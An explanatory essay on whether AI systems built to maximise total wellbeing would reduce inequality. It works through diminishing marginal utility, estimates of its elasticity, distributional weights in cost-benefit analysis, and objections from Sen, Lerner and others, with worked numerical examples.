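# Would AI systems that maximise total wellbeing reduce inequality?

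## The claim and the terms it depends on

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the wellbeing of everyone in a society into a single score, which lets people compare policies. Economists use these functions to study taxes, public health and inequality. The simplest one adds up everyone's wellbeing. It expresses utilitarianism, the moral view that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing. Writers on AI safety have begun to discuss social welfare functions as goals for AI systems. A welfare-maximising system recommends or takes whichever action scores highest on such a function.

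In his 2024 textbook on AI safety, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks suggests that systems built to maximise total wellbeing "might therefore improve inequality", by which he means reduce it. His reasoning starts from diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a resource adds less wellbeing than the one before. Extra food helps someone who has none far more than someone who already has more than they can eat. The same is largely true of money. Moving a few dollars from a person with a billion dollars to a person with one dollar would very likely raise total wellbeing, because the poor person buys food or shelter and the rich person hardly notices. An AI system that adds up wellbeing would find this pattern and suggest policies that spread resources more evenly.

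The claim is modest, since Hendrycks writes only "might". He adds that inequality bothers a utilitarian only because "those with less can better use resources than those who are already happy". Equality is therefore a by-product of maximising wellbeing, and if a dollar did more for the rich than for the poor, the same system would send money to the rich. Hendrycks also treats people "with less" and people who are "already happy" as separate groups, but someone can be short of resources and still be happy.

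### Wellbeing, resources and the sum

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Some philosophers say it consists of pleasure minus pain, others the satisfaction of preferences, and others a list of goods such as health, friendship and knowledge, which improve a life whether or not the person cares about them. Hendrycks's claim makes sense on any of these views, though the level of wellbeing a system assigns to a particular life may depend heavily on which view its designers choose.

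Resources are things somebody can hand out, such as money, food, medical care and paid work. A government or an AI system can move resources from one person to another, but it can change how wellbeing is distributed only indirectly, through what people manage to do with the resources they get.

Economists often write "utility" for wellbeing. The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, advises against the word because economists use it both for how good a person's life is and for a number that represents what the person prefers. The two differ whenever someone prefers what is worse for them. The warning applies to AI systems too, since a system that learns from people's choices learns their preferences, and treating those as wellbeing requires a further assumption.

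If w1 stands for the first person's wellbeing, w2 for the second person's and so on up to person n, the plain sum is

W = w1 + w2 + ... + wn.

Total wellbeing is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, with each person counted once and given equal weight. Calculating it requires numbers on a common scale, so that a gain of 1 is the same size for everyone, and the formula has no term for how wellbeing is distributed. Broome sets out a standard test for whether a rule gives value to equality, the Pigou–Dalton condition. A rule passes if moving some wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing which of them is better off, always counts as an improvement. The plain sum fails because taking 1 from someone at 10 and giving it to someone at 3 leaves the total unchanged. Prioritarian rules, which give extra weight to gains for the worse off, pass. In *Equality of What?*, the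 economist Amartya Sen (1979) pointed out that, under this sum-based rule, even the smallest gain in the total outweighs the most blatant inequality in how people fare.

### What cost-benefit analysis counts

Hendrycks compares the welfare-maximising system with cost-benefit analysis, which many governments use to add up a project's benefits in money and subtract its costs. In his worked example, a health clinic costs $22.5 million over ten years and brings benefits of $40 million. Those benefits include $5 million in pay for five doctors and $5 million in pay for twenty support staff. The two entries count equally, although each doctor earns four times as much as each member of staff and presumably benefits less from an extra dollar. *Social Welfare Functions*, a page on the AI Safety Book's website, says that cost-benefit analysis "neglects distributional impacts".

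Some defenders of the method accept the description and see no fault in it. Kenkel (2025), a Cornell economist and former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, treats it as a test of efficiency, meaning whether a policy's winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. He quotes the 2003 US federal guidance, Circular A-4, under which the method finds the option with the largest net benefits "ignoring distributional effects". In one of his examples, regulation A brings $100 billion to the top fifth of earners and regulation B brings $25 billion to the bottom fifth. Standard analysis ranks A first. An agency that picked B would be judging that helping the poor is worth giving up three quarters of the benefit, and Kenkel thinks agencies have no special expertise in making that judgement.

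Adding up wellbeing instead of dollars can reverse Kenkel's ranking without any appeal to fairness. B has the higher total wellbeing if a dollar adds more than four times as much wellbeing in the bottom fifth as in the top fifth. Kenkel is right that someone has to supply that ratio, but anyone who treats the dollar ranking as a wellbeing ranking also assumes a ratio of one to one.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) shows how closely maximising total wellbeing is related to cost-benefit analysis. Suppose each extra unit of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, whoever receives it and however much they already have. Maximising total wellbeing then means maximising total consumption, which is a matter of efficiency with no regard to who gets what. A utilitarian objective of this kind therefore behaves much like cost-benefit analysis. Any tendency towards equality must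 come from the curve relating resources to wellbeing, because adding up people's wellbeing contributes none.

A welfare-maximising system would add more to existing practice in the US than in the UK. A 2023 revision of Circular A-4 let US agencies weight dollars according to the marginal utility of income, an option that *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) examines. This comes close to Hendrycks's sum by a different method. But the White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). Under the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), officials add up costs and benefits in pounds and then consider separately, where relevant, how these fall on different social groups and places.

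### Ana, Ben and Cara

Hendrycks illustrates social welfare functions with a town of three people, whose planning committee must choose between a health clinic, an after-school education programme and a park. An AI system estimates how well off each person would be under each project. The first three columns below are his figures, and the others are calculated from them.

| Project | Ana | Ben | Cara | Total | Lowest | Gini |
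|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health clinic | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Education programme | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Green park | 3 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 0.23 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything, though in a group of three it cannot go above two thirds. It is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people, divided by the number of people times the total they have. For the park, the gaps are 4, 3 and 7, which add up to 14, and 14 divided by 3 × 20 is about 0.23.

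A system that maximises the sum recommends the park. The park also leaves someone at the lowest level in the table, Ana at 3, and has the widest spread by some distance. Compared with the education programme it costs Ana 5 points and gives 5 to Cara and 1 to Ben, and that single extra point settles the matter. Maximin, the rule that ranks outcomes by the worst-off person alone, puts the education programme first. (Hendrycks later gives different minimums for the same projects, which would put the clinic first under maximin, but they do not match his own table.)

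The numbers in the table are levels of wellbeing, so they already reflect diminishing marginal utility, which affects how much wellbeing people get from what they receive. Because the table does not show who received which resources, it does not refute the claim about inequality. It does show that a system that adds up these levels of wellbeing has no further reason to reduce the gaps between them.

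### Equal resources and equal wellbeing

"Reduces inequality" can mean that people's resources become more equal, as measured for income by a Gini coefficient, or that their levels of wellbeing do. Much of the inequality that Hendrycks documents earlier in the book is inequality of income. He reports that the US Gini coefficient rose by 30 per cent before tax and 25 per cent after tax between 1969 and 2019. His claim about AI also concerns the distribution of resources. Yet when he concludes his discussion of social welfare functions, he looks forward to societies where "individual wellbeing is optimized and evenly distributed". By that point he has also covered prioritarian functions, which favour an even spread of wellbeing, whereas maximising total wellbeing does not guarantee one.

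Equality of income and equality of wellbeing can conflict. If two people have the same income but one has an illness that makes housing, travel and much else more expensive, their wellbeing is probably unequal. A transfer to the ill person would make their incomes less equal but could make their wellbeing more equal. Bernard Williams makes the general point in *Freer than Others*, in the London Review of Books, that equal money does not bring equal achievement because people differ, for many reasons, in their capacity to turn resources into worthwhile activity.

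Sen shows that a system maximising total wellbeing keeps moving resources until one more dollar would add as much wellbeing in one person's hands as in anyone else's. The system doesn't aim to equalise resources or wellbeing. But when it divides a fixed amount among people who all get the same wellbeing from the same share, it equalises both, which Sen calls "egalitarianism by serendipity". If people differ in this respect, equalising the gain from an extra dollar no longer guarantees equality of anything else.

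### What the AI system would be doing

Hendrycks describes three jobs that AI could do with a social welfare function, and the claim about inequality carries different risks in each.

A system could use large amounts of data to predict each person's welfare under different policies and leave the choice to people. Hendrycks points to language models that predict the spread of disease faster than conventional methods and so would help officials compare public health proposals. Developers could also train a system with rewards tied to its effects on people's welfare, even when its main task is something else, such as earning profits for a company. Or they could make the social welfare function the system's objective and let it search for whatever raises the function's value.

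If the system only estimates wellbeing, the committee can see the park's total of 20, notice Ana's 3, and still build the education programme. A system that acts directly on the total builds the park. Hendrycks's wording falls somewhere between these cases, since his systems optimise welfare but "suggest policies" to address inequality.

Even the estimator's job is harder than it looks in the table. Sen observes that how well off people are now is, at least in principle, a matter of fact, whereas how much they would gain from one more unit concerns something that has not happened. A system that maximises total wellbeing has to estimate that gain for everyone its decision might affect.

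Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes into account everyone it affects. A welfare-maximising system is an idealised case of social alignment, which they consider unattainable because no society has an agreed ranking of every possible outcome. They settle for systems that respect the rankings that are generally agreed on. People disagree about how far to redistribute income, so a system held to this lower standard might have no instruction to reduce inequality.

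### What the claim needs

Hendrycks's conclusion requires several assumptions besides diminishing marginal utility. They are needed both for a welfare-maximising system to favour equal resources and for equal resources to leave people equally well off.

- The total stays fixed. If taxing the rich shrinks what there is to share, the highest sum may come from a division that is still unequal. A perfect system would then leave that inequality in place on purpose.
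- People are similar, in the sense that the same resources bring each of them the same wellbeing. Sen expected this assumption to fail very often.
- The measurement is sound. The system needs to compare one person's gain with another's, and errors that understate what poor people gain would steer resources away from them.
- The population is settled. Broome holds the number of people constant when he compares distributions. A sum behaves quite differently when a policy changes who exists, or when designers disagree about whose wellbeing belongs in it.
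- The system pursues wellbeing itself. Hendrycks warns that an AI told to maximise gross domestic product, the value of what a country produces for sale, might promote a culture of work that leaves people less happy. A system could do the same with any proxy, meaning any measurable stand-in for wellbeing, and would then miss the highest sum as well as the equality that was supposed to come with it.

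## How diminishing returns make a sum of wellbeing favour equal resources

Suppose a group has a fixed amount of money to share, and everyone in it gets the same wellbeing from the same income. Because of diminishing marginal utility, the curve relating income to wellbeing is concave, meaning that it flattens as income rises. Under these conditions, equal shares give more total wellbeing than any unequal division.

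### Why equal shares give the highest total

If two people would get the same wellbeing from the same income, moving money from the richer to the poorer raises their total wellbeing, provided the transfer stops no later than the point where their incomes are equal. A dollar adds less wellbeing at a higher income, so the richer person loses less wellbeing than the poorer person gains.

The same step works for a group of any size. Suppose we move money from someone above the average income to someone below it until one of them reaches the average. Total wellbeing rises because the money goes from the richer person to the poorer one without reversing their positions. Each such transfer brings at least one more person to the average, so repeating it with other pairs brings everyone there after a limited number of transfers, and the total rises each time. Since we could have started from any unequal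 division, equal shares give a higher total than all of them.

Economists often use the natural logarithm, ln, as the curve, so that wellbeing = ln(income). Doubling anyone's income then adds about 0.69 to their wellbeing. Moving $1,000 from someone on $100,000 to someone on $1,000 lowers the richer person's wellbeing by about 0.01 and raises the poorer person's by about 0.69. If the curve were a straight line, with each dollar adding the same amount of wellbeing, the two changes would cancel out.

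Continuing until both people have $50,500 raises the total by 3.24. The first $1,000 is about 2 per cent of the money that has to move but brings about 21 per cent of the gain. The last $1,000 adds only 0.0004, which a $20 transfer cost would cancel. A system maximising this total would therefore have a strong reason to relieve poverty but almost none to remove the last small differences in money.

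### Bentham, Edgeworth and Pigou

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form, set out the argument as a list of axioms in *Pannomial Fragments*, a set of notes whose latest sheets date from June 1831. He held that happiness rises with wealth but far less than proportionally, and he doubted that ten thousand times the wealth would bring even twice the happiness. Even if it did, he calculated, a legislator who gives one unit of wealth to each of 10,000 people would produce 5,000 times as much happiness as one who gives all 10,000 units to a single person.

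Bentham also considered transfers of £1 a year. Moving it from someone on £100,000 to someone on £10 increases happiness. He thought that moving it to someone on £99,999 instead would reduce happiness, but those two people would only swap incomes, so the total stays the same if one curve relates income to happiness for both. His conclusion requires another premise, for instance that people feel a loss more sharply than an equal gain. If they do, transfers between people who are already nearly equal reduce total happiness, and the best division is only roughly equal.

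Bentham concluded that, on these direct effects alone, a legislator should take from the richest until fortunes were equal or very nearly so. He still rejected the policy, because he expected it to destroy people's security and their reason to work, and so did not believe the total would stay fixed.

The economist Francis Edgeworth gave the argument a mathematical form in *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879). He wanted to make utilitarianism an exact science, and he drew on psychophysics, the experimental study of how sensation depends on physical stimulus. In those experiments, sensation grew more slowly than the stimulus. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes the people in his model as "quasi-Fechnerian" functions, after Gustav Fechner, who pioneered such experiments.

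Edgeworth imagined handing out resources in small portions, each going to whoever would get the most pleasure from it. Someone who has just received a portion would gain less from another, so people with equal capacity for pleasure take turns receiving portions and end up with equal amounts. People with a greater capacity get more, as the next section discusses. A computer could carry out this procedure if it knew how much each person would gain from each portion.

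Edgeworth also considered the objection that more money opens up new pleasures, such as travel, as well as repeating old ones. Part of the curve might then bend upwards, and he conceded that in that case even people with equal capacities might not all receive equal means. If two people each have $5,000 and each need a $10,000 operation to save their sight, giving all the money to one of them may well produce more wellbeing than leaving them equal. Such thresholds tend to disappear when researchers average over thousands of people, but a system that predicted outcomes for particular individuals would detect them.

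The economist Arthur Pigou gave an early version of this argument in *The Economics of Welfare*. He wrote that a transfer from a rich person to a poor person of similar temperament must increase total satisfaction, because it satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones. He concluded that raising the real income of the poor will generally increase economic welfare, provided that it does not reduce national income. The proof depends on both conditions, that people are similar and that national income does not fall.

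Pigou noted that in a group of more than two people, a fall in measured inequality probably raises total wellbeing but doesn't have to, which complicates Hendrycks's claim. Suppose three people share $30,000. If they have $4,000, $8,000 and $18,000, the Gini coefficient is 0.31. If they have $2,000, $14,000 and $14,000, it falls to 0.27. But the sum of the logarithms also falls, from 27.1 to 26.7, mainly because the poorest person has only half as much. A system maximising that sum would therefore choose the first division, despite its higher Gini coefficient.

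### How fast the value of a dollar falls

The proof works for any curve that flattens, however slightly. Once a transfer has some cost, a system also needs to know how quickly the curve flattens. Economists usually describe this with a family of curves that have a single parameter, η (eta). For income y,

wellbeing = y^(1−η) / (1−η), or ln(y) when η = 1.

The wellbeing from one extra dollar is then y^(−η). If income rises by 1 per cent, an extra dollar adds about η per cent less wellbeing. If one person has a tenth of another's income, an extra dollar adds 10^η times as much to the poorer person's wellbeing as to the richer person's.

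| η | Value of an extra dollar at a tenth of the income |
|---|---|
| 0 | the same |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times |
| 2 | 100 times |

In Kenkel's example, the regulation that helps the bottom fifth of earners produces more total wellbeing if a dollar is worth more than four times as much to them as to the top fifth. If the top fifth have ten times the income, this is true when η is above about 0.6.

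With η above 1, the formula puts a ceiling on how much wellbeing a person can get from money. At η = 1.5, quadrupling a person's income brings half the wellbeing they could gain from an unlimited increase. That may be roughly true, but it should make anyone cautious about applying a curve fitted to ordinary incomes to billionaires.

In *The limitarian implications of utilitarianism*, the economist John Quiggin applies the logarithmic curve to a fortune of about $100 billion, the order of magnitude he gives for Elon Musk's. With base-10 logarithms, cutting this fortune to $1 million lowers the owner's wellbeing from 11 to 6. Raising the wealth of 5,000 people by about 0.2 per cent each would make up for the loss.

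Quiggin is measuring wealth, though, and most of a large fortune is not spent on its owner's enjoyment. Pigou noted that a person with twenty times another's income may consume only five times as much. On the logarithmic curve, an extra dollar of consumption is then worth five times as much to the poorer person, not twenty. A reader of Quiggin's post also objected that invested wealth may support other people's wages. So whether a system applies the curve to wealth, income or consumption can matter as much as the value of η.

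### What the estimates of η rest on

One way to estimate η is to compare people's incomes with how happy they say they are. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, did this with four large cross-sectional surveys, which sample people at a single point in time, and two panel surveys, which follow the same people over time. The surveys covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 and gave similar values of η, from 1.19 to 1.34. At those values, an extra dollar would be worth 15 to 22 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income.

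Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, pooled 1,711 estimates of η for the US and UK from 158 studies. The average was 1.61, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05, which they regard as tight. But because η is an exponent, small differences in it have large effects. An extra dollar is worth about 15 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income if η is 1.18, and about 112 times as much if η is 2.05.

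Most studies of this kind look at how households spread their spending over time. When interest rates rise, a household can gain by spending less now and more later. If extra dollars lose their value quickly, a household will want steady spending from year to year and respond little to the interest rate, so researchers infer a high η from a weak response. Other studies use food demand, insurance purchases or happiness surveys. Acland and Greenberg found no statistically significant differences between the methods.

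That agreement is less reassuring if the methods share a flaw. Hammitt (2026), in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, argues that choices reveal which option a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose someone would accept a guaranteed $10,000 in place of an even chance of $1,000 or $100,000. A person with logarithmic wellbeing would choose this way, but so might someone who gets the same wellbeing from every dollar and dislikes risk. If dislike of risk is the whole explanation, moving money from one such person to a poorer one adds nothing to total wellbeing.

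Hammitt makes the same objection to estimates from saving, since people may simply prefer steady spending. Broome and the legal scholar Matthew Adler avoid the problem by assuming that people are neutral towards risks to their own wellbeing, so any caution about money must reflect diminishing returns. This assumption is reasonable, but it does not come from the data.

Happiness surveys can be used to estimate η without relying on choices between gambles, but each step on the answer scale must represent the same amount of wellbeing, both for one person and across people. Another method infers η from income tax rates by assuming that governments set them to maximise total wellbeing. If a government gives extra weight to gains for the worse off, the estimate of η will also reflect that weight (γ).

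It is much clearer that diminishing returns favour equal resources than how strongly they do. Venkatesh (2025), in *Utilitarianism Is a Form of Egalitarianism*, compares what $500 would do for Jeff Bezos, a professor and a Bangladeshi factory worker. Bezos would probably not notice it, the professor might fly business class to a conference, and the factory worker, whose yearly income it would roughly double, could send another child to school or pay off a medical debt. An AI system could rank these gains without an estimate of η, but it would need one to decide how much total income to give up for a more equal division.

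### From correlation to the effect of a transfer

Cross-sectional surveys compare rich people with poor people, who may also differ in health, education, age and job security. Some people may also earn more because they are happier. If so, part of the gap in wellbeing would remain after a transfer. Panel surveys control for whatever stays fixed about a person, but a pay rise often comes with a new job or longer hours, which also affect wellbeing.

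Only some of these problems distort η. If the surveys exaggerate the benefit of income by the same proportion at every level, the curve is too steep throughout but η is unchanged. Illness can distort η because it can make people both poor and unhappy. If it does this mostly at the bottom of the income scale, the surveys will show wellbeing rising steeply there for reasons that have little to do with money. The estimate of η would then be too high, and so would the predicted benefit of giving cash to the poor.

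A transfer also takes time to have its full effect. Pigou accepted that people who have long been poor might waste a sudden rise in income. He thought the waste would stop if the higher income lasted, because people, and especially their children, would develop new tastes and abilities through education. A survey taken a month after the transfer could therefore produce very different results from one taken ten years later.

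Habits can also make a system that maximises total wellbeing slow to equalise. Galanis and Veneziani (2020), in *Behavioural utilitarianism and distributive justice*, model people whose wellbeing is the same concave function of what they consume minus a fraction of what they are used to. A planner divides a fixed amount among them each period to maximise their total wellbeing over time. Suppose the fraction is one half, two people start out used to 90 and 10 per cent of the total, and each then gets used to the share they had in the previous period. The planner gives them 70 and 30 per cent, then 60 and 40, then 55 and 45, with the shares approaching equality but never reaching it.

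The people who were rich keep more throughout because they are used to more. Galanis and Veneziani note that in this version of the model, the planner could erase the difference in habits with one period of equal shares but does not. They leave open whether this counts for or against utilitarianism. The result shows that a shared wellbeing curve guarantees equal shares only when wellbeing depends on current resources alone.

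### Distributional weights in government

Governments can account for diminishing returns in cost-benefit analysis by multiplying each person's costs and benefits by a distributional weight. The usual weight is the ratio of median income to the person's own income, raised to the power η. With η at 1.61, Acland and Greenberg calculate that a dollar to a US household at the 25th percentile of income should count a little over two and a half times as much as a dollar to the median household, while a dollar to a household at the 75th percentile should count half as much as one to the median household.

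The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) presents weights as a correction of a bias against lower-income people. Acland and Greenberg also see weights as a technical matter that analysts can settle, but they leave any extra concern for the worse off to elected officials. Hammitt rejects this division because choosing η already takes judgement. His argument about η is stronger, but leaving the weights out is also a judgement, because it sets η at zero, a value that hardly anyone would defend.

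In practice, governments have mostly left these weights out. The UK's 2018 Green Book explained how to calculate them, yet Acland and Greenberg knew of no British government analysis that had used them, and they reported none in US federal regulatory review. Hammitt notes that the 2003 guidance that US agencies now follow again does not endorse weighting. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth nonetheless argues that many federal agencies could use weights. Germany's environment agency has gone further on carbon emissions, with damage estimates that give more weight to harm to poorer people.

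### Comparison with others, and social relations

Under the assumptions so far, each person's wellbeing depends only on their own resources. If people also care how they compare with others, equality can raise total wellbeing in another way. Pigou, following John Stuart Mill, thought that comparison matters a good deal to the rich but little to people who can barely afford necessities. When all rich people lose income together, they keep their places relative to one another and much of the satisfaction those places give them. A transfer from the rich as a group would then reduce their wellbeing by less than the curve suggests.

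Redistribution may also help the poor by improving how their incomes compare with other people's. This comparison effect raises total wellbeing only if being relatively poor harms people more than being relatively rich benefits them, and Venkatesh cites survey research suggesting that it does. He also reports a stronger result from later work by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, in which relative income accounted for the whole apparent effect of absolute income. If that is right, raising everyone's income by the same proportion would add nothing to total wellbeing, and η would mostly measure the effect of falling behind other people.

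Venkatesh concludes that a policy that makes the rich much poorer and the poor slightly poorer can raise total wellbeing, if the poor gain enough from the narrower gap. Diminishing returns could never support this conclusion, because everyone has less money. A welfare-maximising system whose model includes a strong comparison effect might recommend such a policy, so its designers would need good evidence for the effect.

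Unequal wealth may also do harm by changing how people treat one another. Bentham thought that the pleasure of having power over someone is smaller than the pain of being subject to it. Venkatesh adds that subordinates usually outnumber bosses. He draws on the epidemiologists Richard Wilkinson and Kate Pickett, who found that almost all the problems more common among poorer people, such as violence and poor health, are also more common in more unequal societies. They attribute this to low status and lack of control, which cause stress that damages health.

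Diminishing returns alone could produce some of that pattern. If an extra dollar improves a poor person's health more than a rich person's, a society with wide income gaps will have worse average health than an equally rich society with narrower ones, even if people never compare themselves with others. So Wilkinson and Pickett's finding does not by itself show that relations between people cause the pattern.

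Studies comparing countries disagree about how inequality relates to reported wellbeing. Some find that the two rise together, some that wellbeing falls as inequality rises, and some find no relationship. Venkatesh replies that people in different countries answer questions about wellbeing differently, and that inequality in poor countries may accompany rapid growth. Studies within a single country, over time or between its cities and regions, tend to find lower wellbeing where inequality is greater. Venkatesh also acknowledges a limit to his point about numbers. When a majority dominates a minority, fewer people lose, so a sum of wellbeing protects them only if each loses much more than each member of the majority gains.

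### Wellbeing itself has no diminishing returns

People sometimes mistakenly apply diminishing returns to wellbeing itself, as well as to resources. *The Equality Objection* (MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell, 2023) gives an example that can lead to this mistake. In one society, 1,000 people each have a wellbeing of 45. In another, 500 people have 80 and 500 have 20. The totals are 45,000 and 50,000, so the sum favours the unequal society, and many people find that wrong.

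They quote the psychologist Joshua Greene's explanation. People are used to counting things such as apples and money, not the quality of experience. When asked to imagine a distribution of wellbeing, they picture a distribution of stuff, and reason that those at 80 already have so much that a bit more would hardly matter to them. But the 80, like the numbers for Ana, Ben and Cara, already reflects diminishing returns. By definition, a gain from 79 to 80 improves a life exactly as much as a gain from 19 to 20.

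MacAskill and colleagues translate the case into incomes. In the unequal society, half the people have $10,000 and half have $50,000. They set the matching income in the equal society at $13,500, though on the logarithmic curve it should be about $19,600. Either way, the equal society is much poorer, since incomes in the unequal one average $30,000. If a system could divide the unequal society's income equally, everyone would have a wellbeing of about 61 on the same curve, and the total would be 61,000. The system would choose that outcome over both societies, and it chooses the unequal society over the equal one only because the equal one has so much less income to share.

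Greene's explanation works against people who confuse wellbeing with money, but not against prioritarians who understand the difference and still think that a gain in wellbeing from 19 to 20 matters more than one from 79 to 80. Their view requires a γ above zero, and no value of η can substitute for that.

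## When some people gain more than others from the same resources

When people differ in how much wellbeing they get from the same resources (their conversion rate), equal shares no longer give the highest total wellbeing. Suppose a person who receives x units has a wellbeing of a·ln(x), where a is their conversion rate. One more unit then adds about a/x. The total is highest when this gain is the same for everyone, which happens when each person's share is proportional to their conversion rate.

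Suppose Dora and Emil have 90 units of resources between them, and Dora's conversion rate is 2 while Emil's is 1. Total wellbeing is highest when Dora gets 60 units and Emil gets 30. If they each had 45, Emil would already be worse off, with a wellbeing of 3.81 to Dora's 7.61. Moving a third of his units to her lowers his wellbeing to 3.40 and raises hers to 8.19.

Making Dora and Emil equally well off would instead mean giving Emil far more than Dora. If having one unit counts as zero wellbeing for both, Dora would get 9 units and Emil 81. Each would then have a wellbeing of 4.39, and the total would fall from 11.59 to 8.79. The welfare-maximising system makes both resources and wellbeing less equal than an equal split would.

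How far the split that maximises total wellbeing departs from equal shares depends on η. If Dora gains twice as much as Emil from an extra unit whenever they have the same amount, her share is 2^(1/η) times his. At η = 0.5 she gets 72 units, and at 1.61, Acland and Greenberg's average estimate, she gets about 54.5. When returns diminish quickly, people with low conversion rates fall less far below an equal share, because the less they have, the more they gain from the next unit. But at any finite η, Dora still gets more than the equal share of 45 units.

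### Sen's objection from disability

Sen based a well-known objection to utilitarianism on a case like Emil's. In *On Economic Inequality* (1973), he imagined a disabled person who gets half as much wellbeing as someone else from any level of income. A utilitarian dividing a fixed amount between the two would give the disabled person less. That person would then get less wellbeing from the same income and also receive less income. Sen proposed the Weak Equity Axiom to exclude this result. It says that if one person would be worse off than another whenever they had the same income, the best division must give the first person more.

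Utilitarians can reply that Sen's example assumes the disability halves the gain from every extra unit. A disability can leave someone worse off and still make money more useful to them. A person who can't walk far may need a wheelchair, an adapted bathroom and taxis. Until they have paid for those, an extra $1,000 may do more for them than for a neighbour on the same income.

The division that maximises total wellbeing therefore depends on how the disability affects the person's life. The table shows the disabled person's share when 90 units are divided in this way between a disabled person and a non-disabled person.

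| Effect of the disability | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra unit adds half as much wellbeing | 18 | 30 | 37 |
| Everything costs twice as much | 30 | 45 | 53 |
| There is an unavoidable extra cost of 20 units | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The first row is Sen's case. When everything costs the disabled person twice as much, each unit buys them less, but they gain more from what it buys because they can afford less overall. These two effects cancel out at η = 1. Above 1, the disabled person gets the larger share, about 51 units at η = 1.61. When the disabled person instead has an unavoidable cost of 20 units, the system covers that first and splits the remaining 70 evenly, which leaves the two people equally well off.

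Real disabilities combine these effects, and not all the evidence supports the utilitarian reply. In *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (2013), Amy Finkelstein, Erzo Luttmer and Matthew Notowidigdo compared reported wellbeing, income and health among older Americans. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a person's number of chronic diseases goes with a 10 to 25 per cent fall in the wellbeing they get from an extra dollar of consumption. On the logarithmic curve, a 25 per cent fall would leave the ill person with 39 of the 90 units. But most older Americans have public health insurance, so the estimate probably misses much of what money is worth to ill people who must pay for their own care.

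A utilitarian can also change what the system hands out. Cash may do little for someone with severe depression, while treatment does a great deal. A system that can offer both may therefore spend more on that person.

Some utilitarians accept Sen's conclusion but criticise his axiom because it requires giving the worse-off person more income even if the extra does almost nothing for them and would greatly improve the life of someone only slightly better off. This is a real weakness, but rejecting the axiom does not show that maximising total wellbeing is right. A rule could give extra weight to gains for the worse off without giving large amounts of resources to someone who can hardly benefit from them.

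### Lerner's argument for equal division

In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner accepted that people may differ in their capacity for satisfaction but still argued for equal incomes, on the premise that nobody can tell who has the greater capacity.

Suppose a planner knows that one of Dora and Emil has a conversion rate of 2 and the other a rate of 1, but doesn't know which. Equal shares give a total of 11.42 either way. If the planner gives one of them 57 units and the other 33, the total rises by 0.16 when the larger share goes to the person with the higher rate, and falls by 0.38 when it goes to the other. The two outcomes are equally likely, so on average the total falls. Any other unequal division also lowers the average total, because diminishing returns mean that a wrong guess reduces the total by more than a right guess raises it.

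Lerner assumed a fixed total of resources and a planner who thinks each matching of people to conversion rates is equally likely. Sen later showed that a planner who won't assign probabilities still has a reason to choose equal shares, because their worst possible outcome is better than that of any other division. In the example, equal shares guarantee a total wellbeing of 11.42, whereas the 57–33 division could produce only 11.04.

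Lerner's case for equality depends on the planner not knowing how much satisfaction each person gets from income, so it gets weaker as the planner learns more. Milton Friedman, who reviewed Lerner's book in 1947, asked whether Lerner would agree to give a hundred Americans enormous incomes if someone discovered that they got vastly more satisfaction from income than everybody else. The philosopher Robert Nozick later imagined a more extreme case, the "utility monster", a being that gains so much from every resource that a utilitarian would give it everything.

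### How better predictions undo it

Suppose the planner now has a system that assigns a 90 per cent probability to Dora having the higher conversion rate. Her expected rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, and Emil's is 1.1. To maximise expected total wellbeing, the planner divides the units in proportion to these expected rates, which gives Dora 57 and Emil 33. If the system assigns a probability of p instead, Dora gets 30 × (1 + p) units, which rises from 45 when p is 0.5, no better than a guess, to 60 when p is 1.

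A system that is better at detecting how individuals differ may therefore recommend less equality, even if its objective and the people stay the same. Hendrycks's argument relies on a system finding that poor people gain more from an extra dollar. A system that knows only people's incomes would find little beyond this pattern. A more capable one would also find differences between people with the same income, and each difference it finds is a reason to treat them unequally. Still, in this example, knowing for certain who has which rate raises total wellbeing by as much as adding 5.8 per cent more resources and dividing them equally.

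An overconfident system can reduce both equality and total wellbeing. A 57–33 division produces more total wellbeing than equal shares only if the system is right at least about 70 per cent of the time. If its confidence is 90 per cent but it is right only 60 per cent of the time, Emil gets less and total wellbeing is lower on average. The system may also mistake a measurement error for a low conversion rate, for instance if Emil gains as much as Dora but reports it less readily.

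Better information can also help the worse off. Suppose Emil has the same curve as Dora but faces an unavoidable cost of 20 units. A planner who doesn't know which of them faces it gives each 45 units, while a system that identifies Emil gives him 55 and Dora 35. Better prediction makes resources less equal in both examples, but it makes wellbeing equal in this one and widens the wellbeing gap when Emil has a low conversion rate.

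### People who are used to more

A system could learn from tax records alone how people's income expectations differ, because those expectations depend partly on past income. In a 1980 article that Galanis and Veneziani summarise, the economist Richard Layard modelled people who care about both their actual income and the income they expected. If past income shapes their expectations, a planner who maximises total satisfaction won't divide income equally. Layard concluded that "yesterday's rich should have higher net incomes than if all had the same expectations".

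He suspected that the difference would eventually disappear if people's expectations adjusted to what they received and the planner valued future wellbeing as much as present wellbeing. In Galanis and Veneziani's model of habits, the difference shrinks but doesn't disappear.

Habits in that model work mathematically like an unavoidable extra cost, so the calculation that compensates a disabled person for the cost of a wheelchair also compensates a formerly rich person for expensive habits. Many people would support the first and reject the second, but both count the same way in a plain sum of wellbeing.

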